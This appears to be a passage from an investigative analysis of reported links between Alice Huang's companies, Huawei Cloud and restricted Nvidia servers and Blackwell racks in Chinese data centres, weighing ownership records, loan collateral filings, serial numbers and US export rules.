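The research came from Tesari, a private intelligence company that works for businesses and the US government. Its analysts used Chinese corporate records and media reports and gave their findings only to CNBC, which translated and reviewed the material, according to International Business Times' *Alice Huang Held Stake in Data Center Network* (2026). Much of China's company register is public, so other reporters can check the shareholdings more easily than the $7.5 billion estimate or the spying allegation, which both depend on unnamed people.

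Tesari sells this kind of research, and a scoop about Nvidia is good advertising. I see no reason in that to doubt the register entries, but Tesari's interpretation of them should be treated separately. Il Giornale's *Caso Jensen Huang, spuntano nuovi legami tra Alice e Huawei* (2026) reports that Brian Andersen, a Tesari vice-president and former supervisory agent at Homeland Security Investigations, said the activity justified an investigation into national security and the spread of sensitive technology. That is a weaker claim than saying Tesari had found a crime. The Italian newspaper adds that the findings are enough to suspect export-control violations, conspiracy and smuggling, but doesn't make clear whether this is Andersen's view or its own. It also presents the unproven claim that Alice Huang is a spy as fact.

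### From Alice Huang to Huawei Cloud

The chain starts with Hexi, the Shanghai investment firm that Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, founded in 2010. She became a co-owner in 2016. In 2021 Hexi bought 27 per cent of Shanghai Century Longteng, which develops data centres. (Century Longteng is a different company from Century Litong, which rents out servers, and from the games group Century Huatong.) Century Longteng held a controlling stake in Shenzhen Yifeng Technology, and Huawei's cloud subsidiary was a customer of Yifeng's data centre.

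| Link | Size | Reported dates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang's share of Hexi | Not reported | From 2016 |
| Hexi's share of Century Longteng | 27 per cent | 2021 to 2024 |
| Century Longteng's share of Shenzhen Yifeng | 50.1 per cent | During Hexi's investment |
| Huawei Cloud's relationship with Shenzhen Yifeng | Customer | Not reported |

Multiplying the two known stakes gives Hexi an indirect interest of about 13.5 per cent in Yifeng. Alice Huang's own interest was smaller because she shared Hexi with others. If she owned half of Hexi, for example, she would have been entitled to just under 7 per cent of Yifeng's profits.

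She could not have controlled Yifeng through these shares alone. Century Longteng could outvote Yifeng's other owners, but Hexi held only 27 per cent of Century Longteng, too little even to block the major decisions that require a two-thirds majority under Chinese company law. Hexi may have had allies among Century Longteng's other shareholders, though. The company's name and the date of Hexi's investment suggest that it is the data-centre business that Century Huatong founded in 2021 with an investment company linked to Alice Huang. If so, Hexi's main partner was Century Huatong, with which it had done deals for years.

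International Business Times reports that Hexi also guaranteed loans that financed the Shenzhen data centre. Hexi would have to repay the lender if the borrower could not, so it stood to lose more than the value of its shares. A firm taking on that risk would normally ask who was going to pay for the space. The guarantee makes it more likely that Hexi's managers knew about Huawei, though Alice Huang may not have handled the matter herself.

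The registered percentages may also be incomplete. According to Zhou, China's securities regulator found that in 2015 Hexi had traded a listed company's shares through several accounts and failed to disclose that their combined holding exceeded 5 per cent, reaching 8.3 per cent at one point. The case did not involve data centres, but it is a reason to check for interests Hexi may hold under other names.

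How much Huawei mattered to Yifeng is unclear. Il Giornale calls Huawei Cloud the data centre's main customer, while the South Korean news site Newsway (2026) calls it one of the main customers. Huawei Cloud is one of China's largest cloud companies, so anyone who invested in enough Chinese data centres would probably have it as a client at one of them. Kang invested in many. Between 2021 and 2024 his companies had links to more than $9 billion of proposed investments, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help* (2026).

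Tesari also found an older deal that is more relevant to Megaspeed than to Huawei. In 2019 Alice Huang sold a cloud company called Osmanthus to 7Road, the games company whose Singapore subsidiary later became Megaspeed. She had therefore run a cloud business and dealt with Megaspeed's former parent four years before she took charge of Megaspeed, which helps explain her sudden appearance at the head of a dormant games company.

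### The overlap with Megaspeed's purchases

Sky TG24's *Nvidia, media* (2026) reports that Alice Huang held the Huawei-linked interests while she was doing business with Nvidia. The dates support this for 2023 and part of 2024, since Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer in 2023 and Hexi kept its stake in Century Longteng until sometime in 2024.

The overlap with Megaspeed's large purchases was much shorter. The import records for its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, begin in June 2024, so Hexi could have held the stake for at most the first seven months of those deliveries. If it sold before June, there was no overlap. The month of the sale matters because about half of the nearly $2 billion of equipment in those records arrived between June and August 2024. The GB300 order of July 2025 came well after Hexi had sold its stake. Investigators would also want to know who bought the shares,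 since a sale to a relative or business partner could have left Alice Huang with an interest.

Il Giornale reports that Alice Huang and Jensen Huang first appeared together in public in December 2023, six months before the Taipei party. The linked companies were allegedly involved in supplying Huawei at around the same time. No public evidence connects the appearance to the alleged supply, though the timing is suggestive.

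Nvidia had a commercial reason to care about the connection. In February 2024 it named Huawei as a major competitor, according to *Nvidia just indicated perhaps its biggest competitor in China* (Lim, 2024). The two companies competed in AI chips, central processors and networking chips, according to Journal du Net's *Alice Huang était proche du plus important concurrent chinois de Nvidia* (2026). A supplier would normally want to know if an important customer's chief executive had money in a business that served a rival. But Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's shareholders would not have led it to Hexi.

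### Did the linked companies supply Huawei?

The press accounts seem to contradict each other. The summary in Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang linked to businesses that worked with Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei* (2026) says that the firms "supplied Nvidia computing power to Huawei", while International Business Times wrote that the investigation "uncovered no evidence of unauthorized Nvidia chip transfers".

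Both statements can be true, because a company could have supplied Huawei by remote access without handing over a single chip.

The Hindustan Times summary also makes the claim sound more direct than it was. According to Journal du Net, documents examined by CNBC show that companies linked to Alice Huang were "linked" to the supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei. A company could fit that description if it had lent money, provided a building or introduced the two sides. The wording also changed in translation. Journal du Net says the companies benefited Huawei, il Giornale says they benefited from Huawei, and Sky TG24 says both in one paragraph. A data centre benefits from Huawei if Huawei is a paying customer, which is much less serious than helping Huawei get scarce chips.

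The "no evidence" sentence is also easy to misread. Company registers list shareholders and directors, not shipments or serial numbers, so Tesari would probably have found no chip transfers in them even if there had been many. Newsway reports more carefully that nobody had yet confirmed a specific illegal act.

The Nvidia computing power also may not have come from Yifeng. Press accounts of CNBC's documents do not identify the supplier, the chip model, the number of chips or their location. Yifeng may have provided only the building, electricity and cooling, because large cloud companies often rent space in someone else's data centre and install their own servers. If so, Huawei Cloud's machines in Shenzhen could have contained Huawei's own chips, and the ownership chain would still be accurate but have nothing to do with Nvidia. A contract or equipment list naming the chips would be far better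 evidence than another shareholding.

### What would have been unlawful

US export law does not prohibit someone in China from owning shares in a data centre that serves Huawei. Whether anyone broke the law depends on which chips were involved, how they reached the data centre and who received them.

A Chinese data centre could lawfully have had some Nvidia chips in December 2023, such as A100s, A800s or H800s that it bought before the restrictions on each took effect. An H100 would be much harder to explain. If the machines were outside China and Huawei used them over a network, the operator could have relied on the published BIS opinions on cloud computing.

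The Entity List restriction on Huawei also covers the weaker chips. BIS added Huawei's main cloud subsidiaries to the list in August 2020, so Huawei Cloud was not exempt as an unlisted affiliate. Delivering A800 servers to it without a licence would have broken US rules even if the servers had entered China legally, because the rules also cover transfers within a country.

An operator that bought chips specifically to rent them to Huawei would have taken a bigger risk. Prosecutors could argue that Huawei was the real buyer, as with Alibaba's deposits at Megaspeed. A sale to Huawei needed a licence because Huawei, unlike Alibaba, was on the Entity List.

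US authorities pursue foreign companies over sales to Huawei. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million to settle allegations that it improperly exported technology products to Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. In November 2026, a US jury convicted Huawei itself of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud, according to PBS News' *U.S. jury finds Chinese tech giant Huawei guilty of conspiracy* (2026). The verdict has no reported connection with Alice Huang.

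A criminal case against Alice Huang would require proof that she wilfully took part in a violation. Her shareholding is evidence that she stood to gain if Yifeng did well, but prosecutors would need evidence of what she knew or did, such as her messages about the chips or orders she had approved.

### Why Huawei might want Nvidia chips

Huawei sells its Ascend chips as a replacement for Nvidia's, but its cloud business could still have a use for Nvidia machines. Many of its customers have software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and those programs do not run on Ascend chips unless engineers adapt them. Dependence on CUDA was one reason large Chinese technology companies avoided Huawei's chips, along with overheating, according to Wccftech's *China's tech titans aren't buying Huawei chips due to overheating issues*. That article predates the Ascend 950, so the overheating may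 no longer be a problem. If Huawei Cloud rented Nvidia machines from another company, it could keep customers who were unwilling to rewrite their programs. Huawei's clients would then be using the chips, and its own engineers might never use them.

Huawei is also short of chips. Its output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data quickly to the processor. Somala and Bye's study for Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. They expect the gap to shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories make more, but by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing performance from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei producing about 1 per cent as much computing performance as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory that year, it would reach only about 11 per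 cent. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip made that way is not due until 2030.

Jensen Huang has described Huawei as a much stronger rival. In May 2026 he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, and he blamed US export controls, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). He had a commercial interest in saying so. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two companies' chips and production and concluded that Huawei "is not a rising competitor". The two views can be reconciled, since Huawei can win Chinese customers because Nvidia is not allowed to supply them. Selling chips to those customers would worsen Huawei's own shortage by leaving fewer for its cloud.

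These figures describe Huawei in 2026, while CNBC's documents concern late 2023. Huawei probably had just as much reason to want Nvidia's chips then, when the H100 was well ahead of anything Huawei made. But so did almost every other AI company in China, which makes the motive only weak evidence that Huawei obtained the chips through Alice Huang's companies.

### The replies

Il Giornale, which gives the fullest account of Tesari's findings, reports no reply from Alice Huang, Huawei, Nvidia, Megaspeed, Hexi, Century Longteng or Yifeng.

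Megaspeed's general denial of wrongdoing, which China Money Network repeats, does not address the Huawei allegation. Megaspeed's statement that Alice Huang left in August 2025 also does little to answer it, because Hexi's reported investment had ended by then and Megaspeed was not part of the ownership chain.

Nvidia said in December that it had followed the export rules, after The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Those places do not include Shenzhen, where Yifeng has its data centre.

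## AI servers pledged for loans in China, late November 2026

A server with eight of Nvidia's best GPUs costs as much as a house, so Chinese data-centre companies often borrow to buy these servers, which creates publicly searchable records. On 25 November 2026, Reuters reported on dozens of these records in an article that The Korea Times also published. Companies tied to Alice Huang's family and associates had raised money against up to 764 AI servers and computing modules valued at $270 million. The records also listed $31 million of networking equipment.

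Megaspeed's import records trace equipment only as far as Malaysia, whereas these records show powerful AI hardware inside China. Reuters cautioned that these records do not show whether the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered the country.

### How a company borrows against servers

A company can borrow from a bank by pledging servers it owns. It keeps using them, but the bank can seize and sell them if the company does not repay. A leasing company can also buy servers and rent them out for a few years, usually giving the renter an option to buy them cheaply at the end. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells servers it already has to the leasing company and rents them back, often without moving them. The date of a leaseback is therefore weak evidence of when the servers arrived.

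Century Litong, the server-rental company at the centre of the alleged network, relied heavily on leases. In July 2024 its parent, Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, disclosed Century Litong's 40-month lease from Jiangnan Financial Leasing. Lettall guaranteed 185 million yuan (about $26 million) of the debt.

Lenders and leasing companies register their claims on equipment with the credit reference centre of China's central bank. These collateral filings name the two parties and describe the equipment, sometimes with its value, location, model and serial numbers. Lenders can look up a borrower before lending, and the lender that registered first generally has the first claim on the equipment. The lender enters the details itself, and the registry does not inspect the equipment or check its value.

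A lender wants an accurate description of the collateral because without one it may be unable to prove which machines it has a claim on. A borrower that lies about its collateral risks a fraud case. But the number of servers at a named site may be enough to identify the machines, and a borrower with smuggled chips would have good reason to leave out the model.

The servers' stated values are less reliable, because a high valuation supports a larger loan and a lender with a guarantee from the borrower's parent has less reason to question it. 李丹Fintalk describes an alleged chain of markups in Alice Huang's Chinese businesses. One linked company sold expensive software to another, Kezhan, which bundled it with servers and sold the bundle to data-centre parks at a still higher price. Most of the money came from local governments and lenders. Shanghai officials suspected that some of the trade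 existed mainly to generate invoices, and the companies could not give them a convincing explanation. The allegation concerns parks in Wuhu and two other places, not Century Litong's leases in Shanghai.

### The borrowers and their lenders

| Borrower | Lender | Date | Equipment | Reported amount | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century Litong, five leases | Several, apparently including an arm of AVIC | May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million) | Four of the five leases list a Shanghai data centre |
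| Wuhu Century Longteng | Ping An Bank | April 2026 | 252 AI computing modules | $70 million loan | Not stated |

The leasing arm of AVIC, a Chinese state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers worth $57 million. As the lessor, it would normally have been their legal owner. Leasing companies own many machines that only their customers operate, so this is not evidence that AVIC used the servers for military work.

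The Wuhu modules work out at about $278,000 each, close to the price of a single server, so they are probably not whole racks like the 249 "modules" that Speedmatrix ordered. If all 764 units have eight GPUs each, they contain about 6,100 chips, or 2.5 per cent of the 240,000 that The Information attributed to the wider network.

Lettall's accounts make the size of the Shanghai leases believable. Century Litong had total assets of 2.55 billion yuan and debts of 1.95 billion at the end of 2024, according to Lettall's April 2025 filing (利通电子, 2025). The leased servers would make up a little over half of those assets. Lettall was then guaranteeing 990 million yuan of Century Litong's debt and planned to raise the limit to 2.5 billion, about one and a half times Lettall's own net assets. A year earlier, Lettall reported no such guarantees outstanding (利通电子, 2024).

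This was a big change for a maker of metal parts and electronic components. The reply by Lettall (利通电子), *关于上海证券交易所对公司2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), records that the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked the company to explain its 2024 results, in which computing revenue and margins rose sharply while the older businesses declined. Lettall has kept borrowing to expand. 证券时报's *利通电子拟新增50亿元授信 再推40亿元担保额度加码算力业务* reports plans for another 5 billion yuan of credit and 4 billion yuan of guarantees.

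### How close the borrowers were to Alice Huang

Century Litong began in 2023 as a subsidiary of Century Longteng. An investment company linked to Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, and her sister, Huang Yu, used to hold shares in Century Longteng, and a 2022 local government announcement named Kang as its executive director.

By April 2024, however, Lettall owned 95.1 per cent of Century Litong, and it soon bought the rest. The five leases began in May. Huang Yu controlled the Wuhu company through investment vehicles until early 2026, according to China Money Network, and the company pledged the modules that April. On paper, therefore, Alice Huang's relatives controlled neither company when it raised the money.

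李丹Fintalk reports that Alice Huang founded the company that later controlled the Wuhu project and transferred the company to her sister in 2017, but that people familiar with the matter say she remained its real controller. There is no similar claim about Lettall. Both borrowers can fairly be described as historically linked to Alice Huang, but this does not mean that she owned the $270 million of equipment.

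### $270 million, $301 million and $349 million

The $270 million covers the servers and modules. Adding the $31 million of networking equipment gives the $301 million figure in Open Magazine's *Alice Huang-linked firms tied to $301 million China AI hardware trail* (2026).

The exchange rate cannot explain the difference either. Reuters converted 1.42 billion yuan to $200 million, at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar. In September 2026 Lettall converted $80 million to about 550 million yuan for a planned Hong Kong subsidiary, a rate of just under 6.9. At that rate the Shanghai leases would be worth about $207 million, only $7 million more. AsiaOne's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show* (2026) gives a third figure, S$349 million, which is the $270 million converted to Singapore dollars.

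Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms raised $301 million against AI equipment in China* (2026) reported the value of the equipment as the amount borrowed. Lenders often advance less than their collateral is worth, and the listing of network cards in an inventory does not by itself show that anyone lent $31 million against them.

Reuters' $270 million total may combine equipment values with the amount of a loan. The five leases account for 512 units and $200 million, which leaves exactly 252 units and $70 million for Wuhu. The Ping An loan was also $70 million. If the bank lent less than the modules were worth, the equipment in the filings was worth more than $270 million.

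The count could also be too high, because a borrower that refinances can leave the same servers in two filings until the first lender cancels its entry. Two of the Shanghai leases each cover 128 servers at about $57 million. Reuters treats them as separate deals, and a company could easily order two identical batches, but ruling out double counting would require serial numbers. If both leases covered the same machines, the Shanghai total would fall to 384 servers.

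### Which parts came from Nvidia

The public accounts identify only networking equipment as Nvidia's. An inventory at the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers at high speed, and 730 BlueField-3 units, which also handle network traffic. If that inventory makes up the $31 million, only about a tenth of the $301 million is definitely Nvidia equipment. 美南新聞's *路透社調查：黃樂關聯企業在華融資，登記AI服務器及計算模塊價值2.7億美元* (2026) notes that the filings do not establish which GPU models the servers contained.

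Builders of AI clusters commonly install one ConnectX-7 network card for each GPU, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 eight-GPU servers, more than twice the number in the Shanghai leases. Some of the cards may be spares or serve storage machines, but Century Litong, or another company at the site, may well have had many servers that do not appear in these filings.

The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, says that networking hardware is subject to US export controls. Whether a sale to China needs a licence depends on the product, the buyer and the use.

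One of the Shanghai leases nearly identifies the GPUs. It describes 128 servers with 1,024 GPUs and a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs" (petaflops), exactly 1,000 times Nvidia's published 16-bit speed for an H100. Whoever wrote the filing probably rounded the 1,024 chips to 1,000. The combined figure is far too high for H20s, which are less than a sixth as fast as H100s.

The H200 and H800 have the same 16-bit speed as the H100, so the figure fits all three. Century Litong was founded on 1 June 2023, more than four months before the October rule, so it could have bought H800s lawfully before the rule and leased them out the following year. The filing is therefore good evidence that powerful Nvidia GPUs were in Shanghai, but it does not establish that anyone smuggled them.

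The price evidence is inconclusive. The leased servers have an average declared value of about $390,000, and those in the 989-PFLOP deal are declared at up to $450,000. Speedmatrix paid about $244,000 for an H100 or H200 server. The gap could be a black-market premium, but the declared value could also include Chinese sales tax, software, interest or an inflated valuation.

Some Chinese records are more specific than the filings for the five Century Litong leases. The filings for the two loans secured on Blackwell equipment in Shanghai are one example. In another case, tax invoices listed 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers that the Chinese company Sharetronic had sold to a subsidiary for $92 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that the invoices did not specify the chips, but that every chip option for those server models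 was subject to US controls.

### Tencent and the Shanghai site

The servers in four of the leases were at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing centre, the Songjiang complex that Hexi helped set up. Tencent owns about 10 per cent of the centre's developer, Century Huatong.

That stake gives Tencent little control over the building. In March 2021 Century Huatong sold 50.1 per cent of the operating company to the investment group GLP for 4 billion yuan, according to 李丹Fintalk. Even if Century Huatong kept all the remaining shares, Tencent's indirect interest would be about 5 per cent.

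A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company had never owned or operated the project, that others had used its name and trademarks without permission, and that it had invested in Century Huatong for its games business. 美南新聞 reports that Tencent also denied developing the site. The denial seems inconsistent with the Songjiang government's 2020 announcement of a strategic partnership with Tencent, though a company can sign an agreement without taking part in construction.

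李丹Fintalk lists Tencent among the site's customers. That would be compatible with Tencent's statement, since the company says it uses outside companies to host its equipment. Reuters found nothing to establish that Tencent bought, rented or operated the servers in the filings. In June 2026 Lettall told investors that it had rented out all the computing equipment it owned and that its customers were relatively concentrated, but it did not name them.

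Nvidia, Century Litong, Century Huatong, Lettall and AVIC did not respond to Reuters, which could not reach Alice Huang, Huang Yu or Kang Wei. Century Huatong had already hurried to distance itself from Alice Huang, according to the headline of NetEase's *黄乐资本网逐渐清晰，世纪华通紧急撇清关系* (2026). A week before the Reuters article, Lettall said on an investor question-and-answer site that it had obtained all its computing resources through lawful commercial channels. It did not name its suppliers, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

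### Whether the servers came through Megaspeed

The servers in most of the Shanghai leases could have come from Speedmatrix's recorded shipments into Malaysia, which began in June 2024. The first lease dates from May, so its servers did not come from those shipments unless Century Litong signed it before delivery. The servers in the later leases could also have come from elsewhere, since many companies in China were acquiring Nvidia servers in 2024 and prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe another route through Southeast Asia that did not involve Megaspeed.

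If a collateral filing lists serial numbers, investigators could ask Aivres or another manufacturer who first bought each server, and when. If Speedmatrix was the buyer, the filing would be strong evidence of diversion, because it would place a machine sold to a Malaysian company in a data centre in China. Without serial numbers, investigators would need Century Litong's purchase invoices and Chinese customs declarations, which could show who shipped the servers and whether they arrived before the October 2023 rule.

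## Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, 13 and 27 November 2026

The loan records that Reuters examined do not establish which GPUs were in the pledged servers. Bloomberg found more specific Chinese filings and published investigations on 13 and 27 November 2026. The second placed Blackwell systems at a Shanghai data centre and identified one by its serial number. Blackwell systems have always needed a US licence for export to China, so these filings are much stronger evidence of an export violation than those behind Reuters' $270 million figure.

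### The H800 servers

According to Moon (2026), in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, Bloomberg's first article placed Alice Huang at the centre of a group of firms in China that had smuggled the chips in. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), published a day later, describes a Bloomberg finding in more cautious terms. Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and Chinese government filings later linked those servers to a company called Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. AFP reported that Alice Huang founded Longteng. But Bloomberg said it was unclear how Longteng got the servers or whether she was involved. (The name suggests a connection with Century Longteng, the developer in the Huawei ownership chain, but does not establish one.)

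These servers may not have been smuggled. If they reached Longteng before the October 2023 rule, probably nobody needed a licence. A later transfer to China without a licence would have been illegal, so investigators would want to see the delivery records.

Megaspeed was not the buyer, whatever the dates. If companies linked to Alice Huang could get hardware that other Nvidia partners had bought, Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 would not have ended their supply.

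### The Yangtze River Delta Project

Bloomberg calls the site of the Blackwell systems the Yangtze River Delta Project. It is almost certainly the Songjiang complex where Century Litong kept most of its leased servers, because the names match and Chinese media give both the same planned capacity of 800,000 servers.

Yicai Global's *Tencent Takes Steps Toward China's Biggest Data Center* (2023) reported in May 2023 that four buildings at the complex were complete and at least 10,000 servers were running, a little over 1 per cent of the planned number. Baxtel's *Tencent*, a data-centre directory entry, dates construction from 2020 and operations from 2021, and puts the investment at $7 billion.

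Both sources describe the complex as a joint project of Tencent and Songjiang district, though Tencent denies ever owning or operating it. The investment group GLP bought a majority of the operating company in 2021. Alice Huang already co-owned Hexi when it helped set up the operator, which links her to the site's origins but does not give her control of the buildings today. 7Road still owned Megaspeed's predecessor when it helped Century Huatong buy the operator in 2020, so Megaspeed also has a historical link to the site.

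The Blackwell filings concern two companies with equipment at the site, Shanghai Shuoyao and Shanghai Kezhan.

### The two loans

| | Shanghai Shuoyao | Shanghai Kezhan |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell equipment | A GB300 NVL72 rack | A GB200 server |
| Identification | Serial number | Written description |
| Financing | 96 million yuan ($14 million) | 90 million yuan (about $13 million) |
| Lender | Shanghai Innovation Bank | Leasing firm wholly owned by a local government agency in Shanghai |
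| Date | Documents submitted in November 2026 | Late 2025 |

The $14 million Shuoyao loan is surprisingly large for one rack. In July 2025, Speedmatrix agreed to pay between $3.2 million and $3.8 million for each GB300 rack, about a quarter of that amount. Even with the 80 per cent markup reported in China for smaller Blackwell servers, a rack would cost less than half the loan. Banks rarely lend more than their collateral is worth, so Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment, perhaps including more racks, or the bank may have relied on a guarantee or an inflated valuation.

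The Kezhan filing is harder to interpret because "GB200 server" could mean a single tray with four GPUs or a complete rack with 72. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, which would be worth about $7.8 million at the price Speedmatrix paid. If they were collateral for the same loan, around $5 million of it would be left for the GB200 equipment, enough for a whole rack. But with a Chinese markup, the H200 servers alone could account for the entire loan.

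Nvidia sold H200s to China under licence in 2026, but if Kezhan listed the H200 servers in its late 2025 documents, they were in China before BIS relaxed its policy that January. It would then be nearly as hard to find a lawful explanation for them as for the Blackwell equipment.

If Kezhan's lender bought the equipment, as lessors often do, a firm belonging to a Shanghai government agency became the legal owner of restricted American hardware. This would not show that the agency helped import it. US export controls are also not part of Chinese law.

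### Why the rack is so hard to run, and easier to ship

An NVL72 rack is a cabinet of removable trays. Eighteen of them each hold four GPUs and two Grace processors, and nine more hold the switches that connect the GPUs through thousands of copper cables at the back. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, so engineers can spread a model too large for one chip across all 72 with little delay. Customers pay for these connections as well as for the chips.

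The rack draws about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes. An ordinary server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and fans can keep it cool. The rack produces too much heat for fans, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the liquid passes the heat to the building's water system.

To house an NVL72, a data centre needs heavy power cables, coolant pipes and a floor that can support the two-metre-tall rack, which weighs more than 1,500 kilograms according to The Business Times. Yicai Global reported that the Songjiang complex had all its cooling equipment in place by May 2023, ten months before Nvidia unveiled the NVL72. Someone probably had to adapt a room for the rack, and would have known that it was not an ordinary server.

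Bloomberg recalled in its article of 27 November that Jensen Huang had once claimed these systems were too big to smuggle. Сизов (2026), in *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан*, a Ukrainian translation, links the claim to a Bloomberg report of 17 May 2025. Jensen Huang had said in Taipei that a system weighing nearly two tons would not fit in a backpack. He was right that nobody could carry a rack in luggage, as smugglers have done with individual chips.

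But a rack weighs about as much as a small car, and freight companies routinely move cars. A smuggler using ordinary freight needs false paperwork more than a hiding place. A smuggler could also send the rack in pieces, because the trays come out and two people can lift one. The Information described something similar in its report on DeepSeek. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's GB200 "AI Servers" Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China*, also contrasted Jensen Huang's remark with reports of GB200 servers reaching China. Power and cooling are a more serious obstacle than weight, but a large, well-funded data centre can meet those requirements.

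### What the serial number can reveal

Manufacturers give each rack a serial number for repairs and warranty claims. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number from the Shuoyao documents into a public warranty database. According to bangkokbiznews' *ชิป Blackwell ของ Nvidia* (2026), it belonged to a product of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers and racks around Nvidia's chips, and the model name matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72. A typing error is very unlikely to explain the match, because a mistyped number would probably not belong to any real product, let alone one so rare.

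The match shows that such a rack exists, but not that it is in Shanghai. A dishonest borrower could copy a genuine number from a machine somewhere else, much as the Supermicro defendants allegedly reused serial-number stickers. But this borrower would have been deceiving its own bank, and a bank that lends $14 million has good reason to inspect the collateral. The documents do not establish that the rack was switched on, although some outlets described it as operating.

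Gigabyte should be able to look up who first bought the rack, when, and where it was delivered. Bloomberg sent the company the serial number and asked who first bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, and said that it "conducts all business in compliance with applicable laws and regulations". bangkokbiznews reports that Gigabyte also referred to the laws in force at the time of each transaction. That wording would be consistent with a lawful first sale. Gigabyte could, for example, have delivered the rack to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia before the rules changed that month, without knowing that it was going on to China. In that case, a later owner would have made the illegal shipment.

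Equipment like this often changes hands several times before anyone installs it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* names distribution through resellers as one reason the controls are hard to enforce. Investigators would have to follow the invoices from Gigabyte's first sale through each resale. US rules require companies involved in controlled exports to keep their records for five years, but a small trading firm may have closed or may refuse to cooperate.

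Nvidia gives its GPU boards serial numbers, and Gigabyte would normally record which boards it put in which rack. With Gigabyte's help, Nvidia could identify the boards in the Shanghai rack and check whether any of them appeared in its records of Megaspeed's equipment. A repair request or warranty claim might also show where the rack had been. The electronic location checks that Nvidia announced on 30 November could not show the rack's earlier movements.

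Gigabyte made the rack, which is a small point in Megaspeed's favour. Megaspeed bought most of its hardware from Aivres, including the GB300 racks it ordered in July 2025, so a Gigabyte rack is less likely to have come from that order. Megaspeed could still have bought some equipment from other suppliers.

### NeXPower and the link to Alice Huang

Kezhan is more closely connected to Alice Huang than Shuoyao is. Bloomberg reports that a parent company in Tokyo controls Kezhan. The parent is presumably NeXPower Japan, through which Huang gained a controlling stake in Kezhan in 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg article, lists NeXPower among its subjects.

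If Huang took control before the loan late that year, one of her companies was using a GB200 system in Shanghai to support its application for credit. This would tie her to restricted hardware in China more directly than the Century Litong leases do, since Lettall owned Century Litong when it signed them. Even if NeXPower took over after the loan, people who spoke to Caixin had named her as Kezhan's real controller.

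Prosecutors would still have to show what she knew. Kezhan fitted out server rooms, so its managers would have understood what a GB200 was, and an owner would normally hear about a loan of 90 million yuan. But the managers may have bought the equipment from a Chinese reseller without telling her how it entered the country. Evidence that she approved the purchase, discussed the supplier or received a warning about export controls would be much more useful than her shareholding.

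The link between Alice Huang and the GB300 rack is weaker, although the rack is much better identified. The link depends on Shuoyao's presence at the Songjiang site and its dealings with Megaspeed, and Huang may have left Megaspeed before Shuoyao acquired the rack.

### How close Shuoyao was to Megaspeed

Bloomberg found substantial overlap between Shuoyao and Megaspeed. Shuoyao had not answered Bloomberg's questions for a year, but in November 2026 it acknowledged in a public statement that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers. It described their relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

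A presentation that Megaspeed gave investors in 2024 suggests a closer relationship with the site. Bangkokbiznews reports that Megaspeed illustrated its largest data centre with a computer-generated image of the Yangtze River Delta Project but did not name the country. Cryptopolitan, summarising Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation, quotes the Mandarin presentation as placing the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia Cloud Partner "in a specific area".

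Megaspeed may have had a cluster in Shanghai and preferred not to put that in writing, or it may have borrowed an impressive picture from a project in which its former parent had invested. The presentation is evidence that Megaspeed wanted investors to associate it with the site, but it does not establish that Megaspeed owned any servers there. The image also dates from 2024, before GB300 racks went on sale.

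Bloomberg's 2025 investigation also described a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed and claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia. The company advertised jobs near the Shanghai site working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. It may have been Shuoyao, given the overlap Bloomberg found, though Cryptopolitan does not name it. The advertisements could mean that the GPUs were in Shanghai, but engineers can also manage servers in Malaysia from an office in China, which would fit Shuoyao's description of itself as a service provider.

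There are good reasons to ask Megaspeed about the site, but no public record shows that it bought, sold or shipped either Blackwell system. No exporter appears in the documents, and Bloomberg could not determine how the GB300 rack got to China or how Shuoyao obtained it.

### A few hundred chips out of 240,000

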